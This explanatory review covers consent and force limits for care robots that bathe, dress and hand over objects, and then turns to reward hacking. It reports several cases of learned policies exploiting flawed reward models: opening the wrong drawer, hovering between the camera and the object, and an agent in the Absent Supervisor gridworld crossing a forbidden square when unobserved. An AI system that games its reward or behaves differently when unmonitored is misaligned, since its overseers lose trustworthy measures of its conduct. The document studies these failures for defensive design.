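The safety term also rewards touching. With a weight of 2, the robot receives 98 for a 1-newton touch and 0 for no contact. If "contact" in the formula means contact with the hand, a robot that lifted the screw without touching the palm would receive less than one that touched the palm lightly.

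### The comparison with constrained training

Mulkana and colleagues compared their robot with two methods that treat force as a constraint: constrained policy optimization (CPO) and soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. The results come from 1,000 simulated attempts.

| Method | Success | Average time | Average force | Violations | Stated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N | 1 | 0.20% |
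| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N | 7 | 2.41% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N | 1 | 0.20% |

Some of these figures disagree. One violation in 1,000 is 0.1%, not 0.20%, and seven are 0.7%, not 2.41%. The abstract also gives the success rate as 87.7%.

The difference in success is large by either figure, but the safety comparison is weak. One violation in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, so the data don't establish whether the penalty or the multiplier is safer. A robot that seldom reaches the hand also has fewer chances to hurt it. The paper doesn't state the force budgets of the two constrained methods, and those budgets could explain much of their poor performance. The result shows that a simple penalty can work well when doing a task gently is also a good way to do it.

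### The energy filter and 360 handovers

Soft actor-critic learns a policy that acts partly at random, and the team found that with random actions the policy alone could not guarantee safety. For the physical robot, they added a runtime filter that limits kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. With a moving mass of 0.93 kg, the speed limit is

v = √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) ≈ 0.80 m/s

If the policy commands 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.8 m/s and keeps the direction. Slower commands pass unchanged except for smoothing to remove jitter.

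Mulkana and colleagues say this guarantees a contact force below 50 newtons, but that depends on how stiff the hand's tissue is. In the spring model from the section on force limits, an impact with 0.30 joules stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness is below about 4,200 newtons per metre. At 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak would be about 77 newtons. The assumed mass of 0.93 kg may also be too low, because it is roughly that of the gripper without the arm. A robot that presses slowly on a hand lying on a table has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it presses.

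The filter has no input for permission. A gripper approaching a closed fist at 0.3 m/s has only 0.04 joules of kinetic energy, so the filter allows the contact even though the person has refused.

In the trial, each of the 12 people held out five objects in two positions, three times each. Every measured force was below 10 newtons, and 95% of the handovers stayed below 7. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces and the cube the lowest. If the handovers were independent, 360 without a violation would put the true rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. (The paper's statistical tests have the degrees of freedom for eight participants, not 12, and it doesn't explain why.)

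The participants helped keep the forces low. The researchers had asked them to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly so the robot could pick up the object. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within a centimetre of the target. Every handover used both the trained policy and the filter, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The team did not ask participants how the contact felt and left this to future work.

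### PrioriTouch: from a survey to force limits

A bathing robot may touch several parts of the body at once, and easing one contact can make another worse. PrioriTouch, the system by Madan and colleagues described in the first section, sets a force limit for each body part and learns which limit to prioritize when limits conflict.

The limits on touch are based on a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, of whom 49 reported a disability. Participants saw a sketch of a soft, humanlike home robot and marked on a body map with 37 regions where they would accept its touch for practical help, in an emergency and as sympathy. They most often chose the arms and hands. For support or bracing, they mostly chose the upper and lower back.

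The comfort threshold for a body part b is

f_max(b) = 0.7 × f_pain(b) × S(b)

where f_pain comes from the pain measurements of Behrens and colleagues, and S is how often people chose that part divided by how often they chose the most popular part. He and colleagues take pinching limits of 100 newtons for the forearm and 60 for the abdomen from the same table. With those values, the forearm would have a threshold of 70 newtons if it were the most popular part. An abdomen chosen a quarter as often would have 0.7 × 60 × 0.25 = 10.5 newtons.

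The higher thresholds are doubtful measures of comfort. The formula by Behrens and colleagues implies that 70 newtons on the upper arm already causes pain in about 41% of men and 71% of women. The robot can lower a threshold after a complaint, but by then the person may be in pain.

The lower thresholds have a different problem, because the formula turns disagreement about whether to allow touch into a lighter touch. How often people choose a region shows how many of them accept touch there, not how hard a touch they accept. Suppose 90 of the 98 people choose the forearm and three choose a region with a pain limit of 60 newtons. S is then 3/90, and the threshold is 1.4 newtons. The robot may then lightly touch that region on the 95 people who didn't choose it, and its touch may be too weak to help the three who did.

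Even a threshold of zero wouldn't prevent contact, because the controller reacts only after contact has begun. A designer could instead use the survey to decide which body parts to ask about first. Each person's answer would then either set a barrier around that part or allow contact there, and force limits would apply only where contact is allowed.

### Deciding which contact to ease first

The robot has one objective to follow the planned wiping path, and another for each body part it is touching, to bring the force there below that part's threshold. PrioriTouch puts these objectives in strict order through *null-space control*. The null space of an objective is the set of joint movements that don't affect it. The controller removes from each objective's motor torques the part that would disturb a higher-ranked objective, then adds up what remains.

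The arm in the trial has seven joints, and fixing the position and orientation of the washcloth uses six of its seven degrees of freedom. If wiping takes priority, the robot can relieve pressure on the torso only by swinging its elbow, the one movement left over. Giving priority to relieving that pressure makes the wiping less accurate.

A *contextual bandit* chooses the order. This is a learning algorithm that observes the situation, picks an option and learns from the immediate result, without planning ahead. It fills the ranks from the top, each time taking the candidate with the highest score:

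score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty

The second part makes it try options it has little data on. It takes into account the current forces, the error in the washcloth's position and the ranks already filled. Its reward is higher when the ranking matches the person's complaint and lower when a force exceeds its threshold.

Trying out rankings on a person could hurt them, so the robot practises in a simulation of the scene. When someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the threshold for the abdomen, moves away to a safe position, practises in the simulation until its ranking stops changing, and resumes. The practice took 52 seconds on average at first and about 30 later. Moving away is a good response to a complaint, but the robot then returns to the same task without checking whether the person wants it back.

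In simulated bed baths, the learned ranking led to significantly fewer threshold violations than either a fixed ranking or a heuristic that put the largest excess force first. The team then compared the learned ranking with the heuristic on eight people as the robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs.

| Average rating out of 5 | Heuristic | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
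| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight preferred the learned ranking. The largest gain was in cleaning, which may be the main reason they preferred it. Comfort and safety were already close to the maximum, which left little room to detect an improvement.

### Dressing with a force filter

*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses both a reward and a filter to guide a robot pulling a sleeve up someone's arm. Simulators can show roughly what cloth looks like on an arm but not how hard it pulls. The team therefore trained a camera-based policy in simulation, rewarding mainly progress along the arm, and used 264 real dressing trials on 11 people to learn to predict force.

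At each step, the robot samples a set of possible movements, discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons, and makes the remaining movement that the policy rates most likely. If none is left, it makes the one with the lowest predicted force. This happened in about 4% of steps, or roughly two seconds of a 50-second trial. The robot keeps moving in these steps, but a person in pain might want it to stop or let go of the sleeve.

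Ten other people then tried the filter and two unfiltered versions, in 240 trials altogether. With the filter, the force exceeded the limit by an average of 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 without it. The sleeve also covered more of the arm with the filter, 81% instead of 71%. High force usually meant that the sleeve had caught on the arm, so avoiding high force also kept the sleeve moving.

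The team also compared several ways to limit force. They trained in one simulator and tested in another, which stood in for the real world. Force is in the simulator's own units, with a limit of 40.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force | Practice runs in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force rule | 0.77 | 45.45 | 0 |
| Penalty, one policy using vision and force | 0.58 | 7.51 | 7,987 |
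| Penalty, corrections added to the vision policy | 0.77 | 24.60 | 8,190 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 | 4.83 | 8,278 |
| Filter | 0.74 | 2.65 | 225 |

This is the most direct comparison of a penalty, a constraint and a filter for a robot that touches people. All the methods exceeded the limit, but the filter exceeded it least and needed far less practice. The two versions with a penalty produced very different forces, so the effect of a penalty also depends on how the policy learns from it.

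### When the person moves

Participants in that trial had to hold their arms still. Lakshmipathy and colleagues found that people move a lot while someone bathes them, both voluntarily and because the washing pushes them.

In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the force rule from the filter into the reward. They retrained the policy on real dressing data, with force as one of its inputs and a penalty of

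0.1 × min(1, f/8)²

where f is the force in newtons. The penalty is 0.025 at 4 newtons and 0.1 at 8, and it stops growing there, so 16 newtons costs no more than 8. In the trial, a separate rule stopped the robot at 18 newtons.

Twelve people made everyday movements such as waving and scratching their heads while the robot dressed them. The new policy covered 85% of the arm on average. In matched trials, it dressed more of the arm than the older filter and got better ratings for force and comfort. In simulation, the filter had performed barely better than no force rule. Hao and colleagues explain that the filter has to predict the next force, and its predictions are poor when the arm's future position is uncertain.

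When people lowered their arms, the new policy covered only 60% of the arm with the sleeve, compared with 84% to 93% for the other movements. Some participants pulled the sleeve and the robot down with considerable force. The paper treats this as a failure to adapt, which is right for a person with a tremor or spasms. But someone who no longer wants the sleeve on might make the same movement, and in that case the robot should stop.

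A neural network computes the reward by scoring progress from images, and half of its training labels simply rank a later image above an earlier one. The reward would not distinguish a sleeve that came off at the person's request from lost progress.

In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that goes further in following the person. It learns from human demonstrations instead of a reward, estimates how the arm has just moved, and shifts its gripper to match. In a trial with nine people, it covered 88% of the arm on average, and participants rated it best for freedom of movement. But the robot is designed to follow if a person draws her arm away. Its safety threshold was also 120 newtons at the tool, more than 20 times the limit in the 2023 filter and above the proposed pinching limit for the forearm.

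### A filter that ranks safety above preferences

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, use a filter that takes the situation into account. Their system, E²-CARE, maps the room, the people and the robot, including what the robot is holding. If someone approaches while the robot is holding a knife, the robot turns the blade away. Engineers define *hard constraints* in advance, such as joint limits and a minimum distance from people. A language model adds *soft constraints* based on the task and the user's stated preferences.

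The filter picks the movement u that minimises

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

where u_cmd is the movement that the robot's skill commands and sᵢ is how far the movement breaks soft constraint i. The movement must satisfy every hard constraint.

This system would treat a person's refusal of torso contact as a preference, and so as a soft constraint. Suppose the robot's forearm has reached the edge of the forbidden area and its skill commands 0.2 m/s towards her torso. In one dimension, the filter minimises (u − 0.2)² + u², which gives 0.1 m/s, so the robot keeps moving towards her torso at half speed. A hard constraint would stop it. The soft constraint is a weighted penalty inside the filter and, like a weighted penalty in a reward, it allows a trade between respecting her refusal and following the commanded motion.

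Treating a refusal as a hard constraint would be a small change to the mathematics, but the robot would also have to register the refusal. In simulated bathing tasks, the language model missed about 10% of the constraints that human annotators had listed. It also runs only once for each skill, such as a wiping motion, so a refusal partway through might have no effect until the next skill.

Bathing was the hardest task in simulation. During bed baths, the robot satisfied all its constraints in 65.9% of time steps, compared with 41.6% when it ignored them. Perfect perception raised the 65.9% only to 73.5%, so better cameras would not prevent most of the remaining violations. Human participants tested the robot only in feeding and meal preparation, with five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario. In the feeding trials, they rated the robot as safer and more appropriate with the constraints than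 without.

### What penalties, priorities and filters achieved

| System | Where the contact rule sits | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | Penalty, plus a filter on speed | 12 | All forces below 10 N |
| Madan and colleagues | Strict priority in a learned order | 8 | Seven preferred it to a heuristic |
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | Filter on predicted force | 10 | Excess force fell by about three-quarters |
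| Hao and colleagues | Penalty, with force as an input | 12 | 85% of a moving arm dressed |
| Wu and colleagues | Filter with hard and soft constraints | 5 per scenario | Higher ratings for safety when feeding |

For dressing, the filter beat penalties in simulation with still arms, but a penalty beat the filter when arms moved, so the trials don't establish that one kind of rule is best. With still arms, the filter also needed less data, because it only had to learn to predict force, while the penalty versions had to learn to act by trial and error. With moving arms, the filter's predictions became less reliable, while the later policy, trained with a penalty, could respond to the force as it changed.

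These differences matter more when a person has refused contact. A penalty on force does not discourage a touch that is light enough. Strict priority can protect one body part even if the robot then does the task less well, but its first objective must be to avoid contact, and PrioriTouch's objectives only reduce force. A filter can block a movement before contact, and it is the easiest of the three to adapt to refusal because, when permission ends, the designer can add a barrier without retraining the robot.

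### Refusal and withdrawal

None of the trials in the table made refusal part of the task, and everyone had agreed to the contact beforehand. Participants in both of the earlier dressing studies could ask to stop, but this was a safeguard that ended the trial, and nobody measured it as part of the robot's behaviour. Nobody varied which body parts the robot was allowed to touch, or counted gentle touches in the wrong place. The robots' sensors would often have missed such touches anyway. The handover robot measured force at its wrist, which can't detect its forearm resting on someone. Only PrioriTouch had touch sensors along the arm.

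Speech is an obvious way to withdraw permission. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 18 older adults change a robot's path, speed and force by talking to it during three assistive tasks. The robot confirmed each change or asked a question, and participants found this more transparent than when it complied silently. But if a person says something like "This doesn't feel good", the robot continues the same motion while it asks what they mean. A safer default would be to pause or ease off before asking. Each force command also multiplies the current force by at least one-third, so three of the strongest reductions leave 1/27 of the original force, and repeating them never brings it to zero.

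*The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing withdrawal of consent. It describes HuggieBot 2.0, a hugging robot built to let go when a person ends the hug. An air-filled chamber in its back detects when the person's hands leave, and sensors in its arms detect when the person pushes back. Each of 32 people hugged it eight times, with the release feature on for half the hugs. In the others, the robot let go one second after its arms closed, whatever the person did. Responding to touch clearly improved people's opinion of the robot.

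Still, a hug is an easier case than a bath. Letting go completes a hug, so releasing the person doesn't conflict with finishing the task or leave her wet or half dressed. Pushing free requires a torque of 20 newton-metres at a joint, equivalent to a push of 40 newtons half a metre from that joint. A frail person might not manage this, and the powered arms don't give way easily. The robot also starts the hug when someone walks to within 2.45 metres. It asks "Can I have a hug, please?", but the published control sequence has no step for awaiting an answer.

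A bathing trial could test how a robot responds to withdrawn consent, with little added risk. Each volunteer would draw a card, hidden from the robot and its operators, naming a body part to refuse and a moment to refuse it. Some would say "stop", some would pull away, and others would move for an unrelated reason, such as an itch. The researchers could then count the refused touches, measure how long each contact continued after the refusal, and record how often the robot mistook an unrelated movement for a refusal.

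## Experiments in which robot policies exploited flawed reward signals

Hao and colleagues trained their dressing robot with a *learned visual reward model*, a neural network that computes the reward by scoring progress from images. Such a model needs only camera images and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", so nobody has to write a reward by hand. However, it sometimes gives a failure a high score, and several experiments from 2026 show that training can then make that failure more common.

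### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a robot tries a task in 1,000 slightly different ways, and each attempt's score equals its true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring attempt is probably good, but it probably also has a large error in its favour. Training makes the robot repeat attempts like that one, and so selects for errors as well as quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward the designer intends, and J′(π) its expected return under the reward the robot receives. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π₁ and π₂ for which

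J(π₁) > J(π₂) but J′(π₂) > J′(π₁)

Suppose a designer wants a bathing robot to maximise p − 5c, where p is the average number of patches it cleans in a bath and c is the average number of steps in which it touches the person's torso. The contact sensor misses one in five of these steps, so the robot receives p − 4c on average. A careful bath cleans two patches without contact and scores 2 under both formulas. A faster bath cleans 2.9 patches with 0.2 steps of contact. Its intended score is 1.9 but its measured score is 2.1, so training favours the faster bath even though the designer's formula ranks it lower. Training also favours any other change that adds between four and five patches per extra step of contact, although such a change lowers the intended score.

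Hackability is almost unavoidable when the robot can give every action any probability. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward therefore defines a direction of improvement, and unless the two directions coincide, some change to the policy raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

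If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, an imperfect reward can rank them without any reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result and shows that a weaker restriction, to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, doesn't prevent reversals. But these theorems prove only that a reversal exists. It may be as small as the 0.1 in the example, and training may never reach it.

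Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It occurs when a policy trained on the measured reward has a lower true return than the base policy. This test ignores harmless reversals in how the two rewards rank policies, but its result depends heavily on the choice of base policy. If the base policy cleans nothing, a robot could learn to clean well while leaning on people and still have a higher true return, so the definition would not count its behavior as reward hacking.

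A simulator adds another source of error because it can mispredict the consequences of an action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to this case, calling a simulator *exploitable* if it ranks two policies one way and the real world ranks them the other way. Exploitability, too, is unavoidable when the robot can vary its action probabilities freely, unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. Choosing from a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that exploitability can be avoided.

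The paper does offer a limit on the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next. The two rankings can't disagree by more than ε in both directions if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is roughly the number of steps that the robot looks ahead. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten actions a second. The robot can earn at most 1 in a single step, and to keep ε at that level, δ must be about 0.0001 or less. If the simulated patient never coughs and a real one coughs in one step out of 1,000, the formula allows a reversal worth about 9, out of a maximum return of 100. That is a worst case, but a simulated patient would have to be very accurate for this guarantee to be useful.

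### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what robots learn from visual reward models. In the main task, an arm must open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A trial counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open and doesn't complete the task.

The team started with a policy that opened the correct drawer about one time in six, then trained it in simulation for 5,040 attempts per run. One reward came from the *Robometer* model (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability of success from eight frames. Another came from RoboReward-8B (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *RoboReward*, 2026), which scores attempts from 1 to 5. As a control, the team also trained policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

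They then ran some of the policies on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. Each hardware figure in the table comes from 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
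| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Both reward models made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The robot learned the exploit in simulation and repeated it on hardware, where wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled under Robometer.

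Whether this counts as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues depends on how heavily opening the wrong drawer is penalized. If only success matters, the robot improved. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as a success is good, the simulated robot ended up slightly worse than it started, because these failures rose by 10.9 points and successes by 10.2. For a robot that washes people, someone would similarly have to decide how many successful baths one touch on the wrong part of the body cancels out.

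The cause lies in how Robometer scored the starting policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. When training maximises reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the best policy changes the share of each kind of attempt according to

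new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

A rough calculation that sets β = 0.5 and gives every attempt its group's average score predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. This is close to what happened. Wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscored the average attempt.

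A designer could easily miss this. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because ineffective failures were easy to recognise and far more numerous. The success rate also rose during training, which would have reassured anyone watching it.

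When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction so that it specified the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It evidently responded to a drawer opening, regardless of which one the instruction specified. A reward model with the same weakness might give full marks to a robot that washes someone's right arm when she permitted only the left, though this is an inference, since the experiment involved no people.

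### Checking the reward before training

The same formula lets a designer test a reward model in advance. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy for 120 to 512 attempts, label and score each one, and flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training.

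The clearest case was a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of the target. The test flagged one of three cube arrangements. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

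The team also found a repair that removed nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures without reducing success, as the table shows. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the drawer looks untouched. Simpler repairs did worse. Less aggressive training only slowed the increase, and giving zero reward whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

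The repair would not solve the problem of unconsented contact, though. If a robot leaned on a person's torso while washing her arm, putting the simulated torso back in its original position would leave the clean arm in the picture, and the robot would keep its full score. The drawer results hint at this. Luo and colleagues also counted every attempt that moved the upper drawer, including successful ones. The share of such attempts rose by 5.0 points under the simulator's own record and by 4.7 under the repaired reward, and both increases were statistically significant. Both rewards scored the middle drawer correctly but had no term for disturbing the upper one.

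### Wrong scores on real robots

Lee and colleagues tested how accurately 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier, score videos of real robots. The test contains 2,831 videos, each with an instruction and a human-checked score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind built for reasoning about robots, was off by 0.906 points on average and ranked 11th. RoboReward-8B ranked first, with an average error of 0.665 points.

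A reward model's average error doesn't show whether a robot can exploit the model. A model that scored 90% of attempts correctly and gave the other 10% a 5 instead of a 1 would have an average error of only 0.4, lower than that of any model in the test. If those misjudged attempts had something in common, such as the wrong object in the gripper, training would steer the robot towards them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real WidowX 250 arm with three judges. The table gives the arm's success rate over 20 trials per task.

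| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot trained with the more accurate reward model performed better, and accuracy also correlated with final success in the team's simulated tasks (0.83). But these success rates don't show whether the robots that learned poorly were exploiting flaws in the reward, because random reward errors also slow learning.

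Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their robot learned the wrong behaviour on the physical machine. They trained a real arm to pick up objects, once with rewards from Robometer and once with rewards from RoboReward-4B, a smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. That score also ended the attempt, so the arm got credit for the mistake and had no chance to correct it. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. Robometer's performance depended heavily on the task, since it encouraged wrong-object failures on the drawer task.

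The usual remedy is to add examples of failure to the training data, because most robot datasets contain mainly successes. Lee and colleagues created such examples by pairing videos of successes with instructions that the robot had not followed, and by cutting videos short. Training on these examples reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.450 to 0.845. But on natural failures from another dataset, they made almost no difference (0.797 without them and 0.806 with them). Luo's robot still learned to open the wrong drawer when its rewards came from RoboReward-8B, which was also trained on such examples.

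*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a learned visual reward model, trained partly on mismatched instructions, to raise success on four real-world tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. But when Liang and colleagues tested a version of this model on footage from their own robot, it detected failures poorly, scoring 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, while Robometer scored 0.81. A care home couldn't safely assume that a reward model that worked in the laboratory would work in its bathrooms.

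### Rising reward without any success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose vision-language model to check whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model's output was the only reward. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. Across five training runs, the robot's reward kept rising, but the robot never completed the task.

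Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction. A second model looks at a few demonstrations and at the reward model's mistakes, then proposes a new wording. The team keeps the new wording if it improves

(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

The small weight makes avoiding false successes a hundred times as important as recognising real ones. On a can-moving task, the best wording cut false successes from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, but it also made the model miss 31.2% of finished clips, all of which it had recognised before. This trade-off is usually worthwhile in training, because a missed success only slows learning, while a false success teaches the robot the wrong behaviour.

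The remedy also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. With the original wording, the reward model often classified failed attempts as successes, and the arm learned a substantially weaker policy. After about 100 attempts, the success rate with the new wording was 20% higher than with the original and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

However, the improved error rates come from the same few demonstrations that the team used to choose the wording, all of which showed the task done properly. Three videos of a nurse washing an arm correctly wouldn't include a hand in the wrong place, so tuning on them might not correct the reward model's error in such cases.

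A model that detects unconsented contact would need the opposite balance between false alarms and missed touches. False alarms make the robot needlessly cautious, but a policy can learn to exploit missed touches during training.

### A sensor fault that rewards force

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a fault into the reward of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The normal reward favors walking forward and subtracts a penalty for contact force. The fault imitates a motion sensor overloaded by hard footfalls. Whenever the total contact force exceeds 400 and the forward speed exceeds 3.5, in the simulator's units, the robot receives a bonus of ten times the force. At the force threshold, the bonus is 4,000 points per step, so the fault heavily rewards the contact force that the normal reward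 penalizes.

A robot trained on a faulty reward got a lower true score than one trained on the correct reward. The experiment was simulated, and the force involved was between the robot's legs and the ground, but a bathing robot whose force sensor misreads hard pushes could face a similar incentive.

The proposed remedy checks surprising experiences before the robot learns from them. When a reward differs enough from what the robot's own reward model predicts, the program trains two copies of the robot, one with the new experience and one without. It runs both copies and scores them with the current reward model. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. If each score is accurate to within ε, the program never accepts an experience that would lower the copy's true return by more than 2ε, because one score could be ε too high and the other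 ε too low.

On Ant, the remedy performed as well as training on the correct reward but took three times as long. A much simpler method did almost as well. The team froze the reward model after an initial period of random movement, before the robot had discovered the fault, and used the model's predictions instead of the measured reward. On average, this matched training on the correct reward in five of seven tasks, including Ant. But in one of ten Ant runs, the robot exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true performance collapsed while its predicted return rose sharply.

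Opryshko and colleagues also examined Laidlaw and colleagues' approach, which penalises the robot for straying from a trusted policy. For four small grid-based tasks, they calculated whether any size of penalty would rank the right behaviour above both the trusted policy and the exploit. In one task, no size worked in any of ten runs, because a penalty large enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out legitimate improvement. In another, some size worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how the team computed the policies. These results show that the approach can fail, but they come from a competitor's tests on toy problems and don't establish how often it would fail on a care robot.

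### Contact that the sensors miss

All these results suggest that any penalty on measured contact would miss contact with skin that the robot's sensors and cameras can't observe. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested it on a person or a simulated patient.

In the earlier bathing example, leaning across the person's torso adds 0.51 to the robot's return if nothing penalises it. Suppose the robot has touch sensors on its forearm but not on its elbow. A penalty of 1,000 would stop it from leaning with its forearm, but it would still gain 0.51 by leaning with its elbow. Measured contact would fall to zero, so the robot would seem to the designer to behave perfectly. This kind of hardware gap isn't unusual, since the handover robot in the previous section measured force only at its wrist.

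If the sensors detect a fraction d of touches, the penalty must exceed 0.51/d to make leaning worse than not leaning. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.51 with perfect detection and 51 if the sensors detect one touch in a hundred. If they detect none, no penalty is large enough. A constraint on measured contact has the same weakness, because a policy whose touches all go undetected satisfies even a limit of zero. A runtime filter that calculates distances from the robot's own geometry could still block the elbow, but only if the robot can locate the torso under the blanket.

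Absent Supervisor, one of the grid-based tasks, comes close to testing this. The shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent is penalized for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The true score always counts the crossing as a violation. An ordinary learning agent exploited the supervisor's absence. The remedy by Opryshko and colleagues prevented this because they had first trained the reward model in a version of the task where the supervisor was always present. Without the check on new experiences, true performance fell sharply even with the frozen reward model.

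For a bathing robot, the equivalent would be to train the reward model where sensors can detect every touch, such as in simulation or on a mannequin covered in pressure sensors. If the model were first trained on data from the robot's own incomplete sensors, it would learn that touching with the elbow carries no penalty. A later elbow touch would then match the model's prediction, and the program would accept it without a check.

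Keeping the robot close to demonstrations might help, though it can limit improvement. If nurses never lean on the torso, a penalty for postures absent from their demonstrations would discourage leaning even when no sensor registers the contact. Luo and colleagues also recommend monitoring training with measurements that are independent of the reward. The mannequin's sensors could serve this purpose too, if the designer withheld some of them from training and used those only to count contacts that the robot's own sensors missed.

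## Case reports: exploited rewards on real machines, and robots that struck people

In a well-known story, the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum connected a neural network to it, rewarding speed and penalising any collision that the bumpers registered. According to the owner, the robot learned to drive backwards because its rear had no bumpers. A vacuum that drives this way can hit the furniture as often as before and lose no reward.

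*Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started in 2018, traces the story to a single tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh. The entry includes no video, collision count or description of a fix. If the story is true, the elbow problem from the previous section has occurred on a real machine. The obvious fix would be to add bumpers to the back. A measurement that doesn't depend on bumpers, such as a sudden drop in wheel speed, would also detect hits that land between the sensors.

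### From the catalogue to the first sources

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is close in meaning to reward hacking, but it also covers evolved designs and other systems that don't learn from rewards.

A 2024 copy of the catalogue has just over 60 entries, mostly about video games, simulated creatures and software. Each entry has a short description and an original source, which may be a journal paper, a bug report, a YouTube video or a tweet. The catalogue has no column for whether the machine was physical or how anyone fixed the problem.

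| Case and first source | Kind of evidence | What the designer rewarded | What the machine did | Repair on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping hand (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) | Published simulation | Clips that human judges preferred | Hovered between the camera and the object | Visual cues to depth |
| Block stacking (Popov and colleagues, 2017) | Published simulation | Raising the bottom face of a red block | Flipped the block over | A fuller description of the goal (proposed) |
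| Block pushing (Chopra, 2018) | Bug report, simulation | Getting a block to a target position on a table | Moved the table | None listed |
| Line follower (Vamplew, 2004) | Published, physical robot | Staying on a track | Reversed along a straight section | None listed |
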